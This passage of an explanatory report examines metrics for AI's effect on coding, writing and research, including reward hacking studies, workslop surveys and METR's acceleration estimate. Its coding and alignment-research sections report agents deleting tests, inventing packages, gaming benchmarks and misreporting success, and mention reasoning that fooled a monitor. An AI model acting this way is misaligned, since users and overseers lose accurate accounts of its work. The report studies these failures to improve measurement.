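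The figure from ordinary work is lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user it had converted the tests. At a 2% rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a month would have about 20 cases of severe misrepresentation. The figure excludes faults that the agent didn't misrepresent, including those it never noticed.

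User reports are less useful for estimating how often faults occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reported incidents, of which an AI classifier labelled 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. A much larger share, 43.4%, involved agents doing more than the user had asked. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. Users also can't report faults they haven't noticed, so the collection will underrepresent the most successful cheating.

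### Training, ability or instructions?

Not every quality problem in a workplace comes from reward training. An agent may also leave a fault because it can't do better or because the request was unclear. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers request more changes after firms adopt agents, but their data can't show which of these causes is responsible.

Limited ability probably explains many of these failures. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps even though nearly all models passed the visible tests. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, many inherited failures came from tasks where the agent had produced no valid change. An agent can't raise any score by leaving a task undone, so flawed rewards probably don't explain those failures.

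Instructions also affect agents' behavior. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed an unobtainable software package. An agent could make the tests pass only by inventing a replacement or changing the tests. An agent system called SetupX did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule in the prompt.

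Matter then built a simpler system that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With it, neither of two models cheated in any of 16 runs. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some agents cheat partly because they have no accepted way to say that a task is impossible.

A larger study found that instructions helped less. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Explicit warnings and a list of forbidden actions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the prompts made cheating more common for four models.

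Even if a clear instruction stops the cheating, training may still have caused it. Training may have taught the model to pass tests by any available means, and the instruction may suppress that habit. It's also hard to tell whether the cheating comes from training or from a lack of ability, because a model that can't build a working compiler has more to gain from a table of answers.

To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to vary them separately. They could start with two copies of one model and train both on the same tasks for the same time. One copy's score would include only simple visible tests, while the other's would add tests of combined features and checks by experienced reviewers. Each copy would then do new tasks with brief instructions and again with full ones, which would include permission to report failure. Suppose that, among every 100 changes that passed the visible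 tests, the researchers found these numbers with a hidden fault:

| Training score | Brief instructions | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tests only | 20 | 12 |
| Simple tests and broader checks | 13 | 9 |

With brief instructions, the narrow score would account for 7 of the 20 faulty changes (20 − 13). With full instructions, it would account for only 3 of 12. Part of the effect of training would therefore depend on how people used the assistant, which a single percentage for "the share due to training" would not show.

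Another 9 faulty changes would remain even with broader training and full instructions. To see whether the model lacked the skill to get these right, the researchers could show it each failing test and ask for a repair. If it repaired 6 of the 9, it had the skill to write those parts correctly, although finding a fault unaided is harder than fixing one after seeing the failing test. The final checks would have to be new to both copies of the model, or the broadly trained one would have an unfair advantage.

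AI developers and researchers using models with public weights could run this experiment. A company that buys an assistant can't change its training, but it can vary the instructions and the model. If full instructions remove most of the hidden faults, the company has an easy remedy even without knowing what caused the faults.

### Which measures the faults fooled

The experiments also show which checks failed to detect each fault and which ones worked.

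| Fault | Fooled | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that look right | Evaluators' approval and the few tests they wrote | The full set of tests |
| Stored answers in place of a compiler | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
| Database features that fail together | Tests of single features | Hidden tests that combine features |
| A compiler that accepts invalid programs | More than 900 tests with valid programs | Tests with invalid programs |
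| Patches that maintainers don't want | The benchmark's tests | Blind review by maintainers |
| Invented packages | Passing tests and the agent systems' own success checks | Tasks with no legitimate solution |
| Answers that depend on a leaked hint | An AI monitor reading the reasoning | A false hint |
| A deleted test that the agent reported as converted | The agent's summary | The full record of the session |

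Agents' own accounts of their work are a particularly weak check. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every AI model it tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models often failed to admit this when questioned afterwards.

Human review appears on both sides of the table, but the reviewers differed. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were students who had ten minutes to judge an unfamiliar program, while METR's reviewers maintained the projects and knew what a good change looked like. Approval from someone with little time or knowledge of the project may therefore reflect how the code looks more than how it works.

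Hidden tests caught most of the wrong behaviour, but only where somebody had thought to test for it. A patch that worked but repeated the same thousand lines in two places would still pass them. For the gift-card feature, the shop could hold back a few tests that combine gift cards with refunds, discounts and dropped connections. It could also ask a developer who maintains the payment code to read the change without knowing who wrote it.

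## Which metrics show whether AI improves writing?

The online shop can run its gift-card code against hidden tests, but it has no such tests for a report. A report's quality depends on what its readers understand and do, and two careful readers may disagree about it. Readers also lose time rereading a bad report, asking colleagues what it means or redoing the analysis, but people seldom record that time or attribute it to the report's author.

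### Faster drafts with higher grades

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Before the second task, they invited a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

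On the second task, people who were offered AI took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes for those who were not. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which texts came from which group, gave texts from the group offered AI an average score of 4.53 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.80 for the other group.

Three graders read each text, and the correlation between any two of them averaged only 0.44. Averaging several graders' scores gives a steadier result. If their errors are independent, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k graders is

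R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two graders' scores correlate at r = 0.44, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of R = 0.70. That is reliable enough to compare two groups with hundreds of texts, but one colleague's score is not reliable enough for a company to judge one employee's report.

The graders also did not have to use the texts or check any facts. Noy and Zhang deliberately left out factual accuracy because asking writers to look up one or two facts would have felt artificial, and checking every claim in an open-ended research task would have cost too much. The tasks required no knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, people who used ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. Noy and Zhang attribute the lower rating to real tasks being longer and more complex.

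Editing ChatGPT's text made no visible difference to the grades. A third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first draft unchanged. Those who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer did not tend to get higher grades. A few minutes of editing might have mattered a lot on tasks that depended on facts.

Later studies found much smaller time savings, or none, when people wrote alongside the AI instead of pasting in a whole draft. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analyses 1,291 writing sessions, people who received suggestions as they wrote a short essay saved about 24 seconds, or 10%. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) had ten people write replies to hate speech. Nine of them took longer with AI, and the average time rose 54%, from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, but other participants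 rated the AI-assisted replies higher on all five qualities. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but measuring only time would have missed the improvement that readers saw.

### Writing with a result to measure

Job posts are easier to judge than most writing because they have a clear purpose. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied 181,962 employers about to post their first job on a large online marketplace in mid-2023. The site offered a random group of them a first draft written by AI.

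In the updated results of *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers offered AI help with job posts spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job. This would probably have looked like a success by the measures in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but these employers did not make more hires. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which cancels out the increase in posts (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01).

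According to the 2024 version, jobseekers sent 106,565 more applications to the group with AI. The 2025 version estimates that jobseekers' losses per post were six times the value of the time employers saved.

One reason was that AI made posting easy for employers who had little intention of hiring. Another was that the posts became vaguer. Instead of requiring four years' experience with two named programming languages, for example, a post might ask for a go-getter with a background in software. Applicants also could no longer use a post's length to gauge how serious an employer was. Without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one, but AI-drafted posts were all about the same length. Fahn and Li make a similar point about office work, where length and polish used to be imperfect but informative signs of effort.

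Wiles and Horton also measured how closely the final post matched the AI's draft, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Employers who got the offer averaged 0.65. Two descriptions of the same job naturally share some words, so the other employers averaged 0.30 without ever seeing the AI's draft for their job. A company that measures edits needs a baseline like this. Light editing also doesn't show that a draft is good, since most employers accepted these vague posts unchanged.

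Outcome metrics can also show benefits from writing assistance. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* describes an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received help from an older kind of software that does not generate text. The assisted jobseekers' résumés had fewer errors and were easier to read. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with them.

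However, some of that gain may have been other applicants' loss. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* summarises a model in which AI makes applications look alike, so employers find it harder to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Each applicant may benefit from a better letter while employers make worse hires. To detect this, researchers have to measure results across the whole market, not only for the people who had help.

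### Workslop

*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term “workslop” for AI-written work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to do the thinking that the sender skipped.

The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month. Those workers estimated that each incident took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people (10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12).

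That total includes time the recipients would have spent anyway. BetterUp's Alex Liebscher told the journalist Katie Jacobs that an incident takes only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If so, the extra cost is about $1.5 million, a sixth of the published figure (20 ÷ 116 × $8.9 million). In June 2026, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* still put rework at $9 million a year.

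Both estimates rely on people's memories of annoying incidents, and people may exaggerate the time they lost to a colleague's carelessness. The estimates also leave out any time that good AI-written documents save. BetterUp has a commercial interest, since its page on the survey promotes its platform as a way to get real gains from AI.

The senders' answers are harder to dismiss, because people have little reason to invent faults in their own work. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality at least some of the time. But many would probably admit the same about work they had done without AI.

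That article further analyses the same survey and does not measure how long recipients take. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of Microsoft staff, also relies on self-reports. It used 22 interviews and a survey of 1,534 workers to find out, among other things, what people expect of colleagues who send them AI-supported work.

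Software logs could replace some of this guesswork. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) describes a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 large firms that recorded how long workers spent reading email and how long they took to complete documents. The trial compared workers with and without Copilot, so a change in reading time would not show whether AI-written messages were harder to read. Workers with Copilot might spend less time reading because it had summarised their email. A trial of workslop would randomise senders' access to AI and measure how long recipients spent on the messages.

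### Five readers of one report

Suppose an analyst at the online shop writes a report on whether to keep the gift-card feature, and five managers have to read it. Without AI, the analyst takes three hours to write the report, and each manager takes half an hour to absorb it. With AI, the analyst finishes in one hour, but the report is longer and its main finding is hard to spot, so each manager needs an hour.

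| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 3 | 1 |
| Five managers | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 |

The analyst has cut writing time by two-thirds, and the company has lost half an hour. In general, AI raises the total when

number of readers × extra time per reader > time the author saves

With two hours saved, the company breaks even if five readers each spend 24 extra minutes, or if 50 readers each spend 2.4. If five managers each lost only the 20 minutes that Liebscher mentioned, they would lose an hour and 40 minutes in total, and the company would still save 20 minutes.

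The analyst could also spend some of the saved time on revision. If 45 minutes of cutting and reordering brought each manager's reading time down to 35 minutes, the total would be 4 hours 40 minutes. That is less than either version in the table, although the analyst would save less time.

### Three times as many books

Book buyers can ignore writing they don't want. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) estimate in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. FlowingData (2026) reports that Amazon said its internal figures showed less growth but would not share them.

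Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's quality mainly by how many people have rated it, which closely tracks sales. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they recorded the counts in February and April 2026, worked out how fast the counts grow at each age, and projected every book's total to six years after release. They did this for a random sample of about 330,000 books. As checks, they also used sales ranks and average star ratings.

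The average quality of new books fell after 2022. The 200 most-rated new books in each category and month showed no detectable change. Below the top 200, the book at any given rank had more readers than the earlier book at that rank. If the number of new books grows from 1,000 to 3,000, the 500th-best moves from the middle of the ranking to the top sixth, so it can have more readers even though the typical book is worse.

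To see whether AI explained the decline, the researchers ran the opening 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through an AI detector. Books with detected AI text had about 61% fewer projected ratings than other books in the same category and month. The quality of books without detected AI text stayed roughly the same, so the average fell because of the added books with AI text.

The 61% gap doesn't measure how much AI harms an author's writing, because inexperienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. Comparing books by the same author removes more than half of the gap. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

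Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books added about 7% to the benefit readers got from 2025's new releases beyond what they paid. The January version of their paper, which didn't use AI detection, suggested a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. Both gains are small compared with the tripling of output.

Sales data are less reassuring for authors. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction books, nearly all self-published. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles but earned 11.3% of revenue. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

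Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Much of that growth occurred because the sample includes only books published since 2023, so it began with almost no titles. Their comparison of each book's sales up to 90 days after release is sounder. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. The later books may have been just as good but faced more competition, so sales are an imperfect measure of quality too.

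### Comparing the metrics

Most offices have no sales figures for their reports, so they have to choose among simpler measures.

| Metric | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Immediately | Padding raises it |
| Drafting time | On delivery | It omits the readers' time |
| Graders' ratings | Within days | Graders may not check facts or use the text |
| Factual errors per page | After someone checks the sources | Padding lowers it, and checking is slow |
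| Edits before use | When someone uses the text | Few edits may mean a good draft or an unread one |
| Recipient's time | After reading | A short time may mean clear writing or skimming |
| Whether the reader could act on it | After the reader has tried | The result also depends on the reader |

Factual errors matter most in work that other people rely on, and fluent writing can hide them, especially if training has made an assistant's wrong answers more convincing. The number of errors per page is easy to distort. Stretching a three-page report with six errors to six pages cuts the rate from two per page to one without correcting anything. The number of errors per claim is harder to distort, though adding trivial true claims would lower it too.

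Checking a random sample of claims takes less time than checking them all. If 2 of 20 sampled claims are wrong, a report with 60 claims probably contains about six errors. This estimate is rough, because a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A company should combine samples from many reports to get a more precise estimate, and record serious errors separately from wrong dates and misspelt names.

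Researchers can also directly measure a text's effect on its readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) includes a study in which 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. That method shows whether a text changed people's minds, but a company also needs to know whether its readers reached the right conclusion.

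The online shop could test this by randomly choosing which reports its analysts draft with AI. Managers would read each report without knowing whether AI was used, then write down what they would do and which figure they based that decision on. Someone who knows the subject would mark the answers, and the shop would record the reading time and any follow-up questions. A manager who finished in ten minutes but decided to cancel the wrong feature would count as a failure, despite the short reading time.

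## Which metrics show whether AI improves research?

The shop can find out within a week whether its managers drew the right conclusion from a report. Scientists write papers mainly for other scientists, who may need years to learn whether a result is true and useful to them. Until then, universities and funders tend to judge research by what they can count sooner, such as papers, experiments and citations.

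### Papers, experiments and citations

A count of papers measures output volume, and a researcher can raise it by splitting one study into three. The number of experiments can also mislead, though it seems closer to the real work, because extra experiments can add more false results than true ones. Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas a year, of which 10 are correct. Its experiments confirm 80% of the correct ideas, but 5% of the wrong ones also appear to work by chance. AI lets the lab test another 200 ideas, but only 2% of these are correct because the lab had already picked its most promising ones. On average, the extra experiments add about 3 true results and 10 false ones.

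| | Without AI | Extra ideas | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Correct ideas | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| True positive results | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| False positive results | 4.5 | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 64% | 25% | 44% |

The lab runs three times as many experiments and has twice as many positive results to publish, but only 40% more true ones. Anyone who builds on one of the false results loses time too. If AI instead helped the lab choose better ideas, the lab would learn more from the same number of experiments, and counting experiments would not show the improvement.

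Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how much researchers use a paper, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else in the field does. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can recognise good research projects, scored projects by how quickly the resulting papers collected citations. Its team came to suspect that this was a flawed proxy.

Better evidence comes from replication, where another team repeats a study to see whether it gets the same result, and from later use, such as other labs adopting a method. In the example above, replication would reveal the fall from 64% to 44%. It would not show whether the true results mattered to anyone, so a funder also needs to know about later use.

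Replication is a slow way to measure research quality. Repeating a study that followed patients for five years takes at least another five and needs funding. Researchers may also prefer to repeat surprising results, so published replications can give a distorted picture of a field. A lab could get an earlier answer by asking a second team to repeat a random sample of its work, starting with data analyses that take an afternoon to rerun.

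Counting discoveries is another option. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up the rate of discovery. These fields suit the method because people can often check a discovery quickly. A computer can verify a formal proof, for example, but not a new theory of inflation.

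### More papers and less informative prose

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector for AI use by comparing human-written abstracts with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper whose abstract showed signs of it, then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted it.

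After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science among other fields, 52.9% more on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8% more on SSRN, for social science, law and the humanities. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv. The researchers used names and institutions as a rough guide to who was writing in a second language. AI may have removed a language barrier for these authors, and some of the extra papers may report good research that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

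Kusumegi and colleagues do not present these figures as causal. They date a researcher's adoption of AI from a paper, so a busy period could look like an effect of AI. The detector also tends to miss people who edit AI text heavily.

For their second finding, they measured the complexity of each paper's prose by sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

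Editors can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful research, just as jobseekers could no longer judge an employer's seriousness by the length of a job post. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may turn to an author's reputation or university instead, which would harm many of the researchers whom AI helps most. They suggest that specialised AI reviewers could check methods and claims, but are unsure whether this would help.

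The reversal does not show that AI made the research worse. The detector finds text that authors left largely as the AI wrote it, and the most complex of these papers may be the ones their authors edited least, which would make complex prose a sign of a careless author. Publication is also an imperfect measure of merit, and papers posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get through review.

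Any wider effect on science seems smaller so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in vocabulary, the range of topics within disciplines and the structure of papers, and found that the overall impact was still limited. This evidence comes from how scientists write, so it can't show whether their results have become more or less reliable.

AI may also change which papers get cited. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, AI adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. The adopters may have been reading more widely. But if AI search tools send many people to newer papers, those papers will collect more citations without being any better, so citation counts from before and after AI are hard to compare.

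The analysis covered only references that the team could confirm were real. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, is studying invented references in a separate project. Language models can produce these citations of nonexistent works because they are good at writing plausible titles and author lists.

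Invented references are one of the few research faults that a journal can count when a paper arrives, because it can look up every reference. But an author can run the same check before submitting and delete an invented reference while keeping the claim it was supposed to support. An assistant may also cite a real paper that found something else. To detect that, someone has to read the cited papers, at least for a random sample of references.

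### Judging AI research by the models it produces

Companies that build AI models can test the product of their research as soon as it exists, an advantage most researchers lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such tests to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main published measure was how fast the company's models were improving, not the eightfold rise in code that Kwa analysed.

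According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment for the work. It measured the models' improvement with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model.

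The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ, used earlier for reward models, keeps the expected score between 0 and 1. The method estimates C, D and a together from the available results, so it does not need a score for every model on every benchmark.

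Analysts then fit one straight line to the index before a chosen date and another after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 is also 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic's progress was nearly twice as fast as before.

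Extra code can't raise this index unless it leads to a better model. But the index covers only well-specified tasks, because a benchmark needs a clear answer or an agreed way of scoring. It can test whether a model fixes a failing program, but it is poor at measuring whether the model chooses a worthwhile question or notices that an experiment makes no sense. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. A company can also tune its models to the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which would raise the index more than it improves the models' general ability.

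The index becomes less precise as models approach full marks. In the formula above, with a set to 1, a rise from 50% to 51% means a capability increase of 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% means an increase of 0.70, about 18 times as much. Near full marks, a few lucky guesses or wrong answer keys can therefore have a large effect. METR points out that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models get nearly everything right), and METR's own public tests have also run into difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

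The estimate also depends on which models and methods the analysts choose.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which argues that someone looking only at released models could miss most of the acceleration. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

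The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 13 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be only a 1.46-fold acceleration. METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

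Faster progress could also have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's judgement.

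### A safety threshold at a factor of two

The choice of metric has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

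An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether progress has doubled. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

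METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, quotes this statement but argues from the review that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

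METR's figure also measures something slightly different from the threshold, which refers to overall capabilities rather than the well-specified tasks the index covers. METR compares recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. If progress was faster than that average in an earlier sustained period, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's.

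Anthropic's staff have informally reported much larger gains of about 12 times from using internal models. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with progress only doubling. Better models come from both more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

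The match between 10 and 12 only weakly supports the staff's estimate, since Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. In May 2026, METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. But the calculation shows that researchers' own speed-up could be six times the speed-up in progress even if every answer is honest.

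### Research that a benchmark can score

Some research on AI safety has a clear score too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. They chose ten alignment failures, which are behaviours a model's developers do not intend, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

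For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They saw the resulting score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is only 20%. An agent therefore gains little by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

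The agents could not see one further benchmark. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise. These results are good evidence for using several different measures and keeping one hidden from the agents.

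Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top score would be about 0.13 too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. The results on the hidden benchmark are more convincing because they do not depend on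 beating people.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score, while others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid steps that broke the rules.

### Research that needs judgement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge which safety research experiments are worth running. The models saw 92 pairs of research proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing.

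With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so even 60% is barely above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general agent tests.

The human figure applies only to relatively easy cases. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. Before the discussions and without this filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. One expert's opinion of an ordinary proposal is therefore a poor metric, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

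Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack. Some of the models' errors came from favouring proposals that answered their question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that better prompts could close part of the gap.

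TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced more useful results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gave agents the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching researchers' choices. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. But researchers also follow fashions, so an agent would score lower for proposing a good idea that everyone else had missed.

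These results are compatible with the success of Chen and colleagues' agents. An agent that can try 150 methods and see a score for each does not need to know in advance which is best. No such score exists for research on how to tell whether a future model is hiding its intentions, so a poor choice of project or a mistaken conclusion can go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe.

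To find out whether experts or models judge proposals better, a funder could pay for both proposals in a random sample of pairs, including some where they disagree. Different teams would carry out the proposals without knowing who had preferred which. The funder would then have to wait for other researchers to repeat the results and try to use them.

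## What happens when a metric becomes a target, and how can it be protected?

A funder that must wait years for replications may prefer to reward something it can count this year, and a company may do the same with its developers. As Goodhart's law predicts, the reward can then make the metric less reliable, because people put their effort into whatever is rewarded.

### Why a weak incentive can be better

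The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

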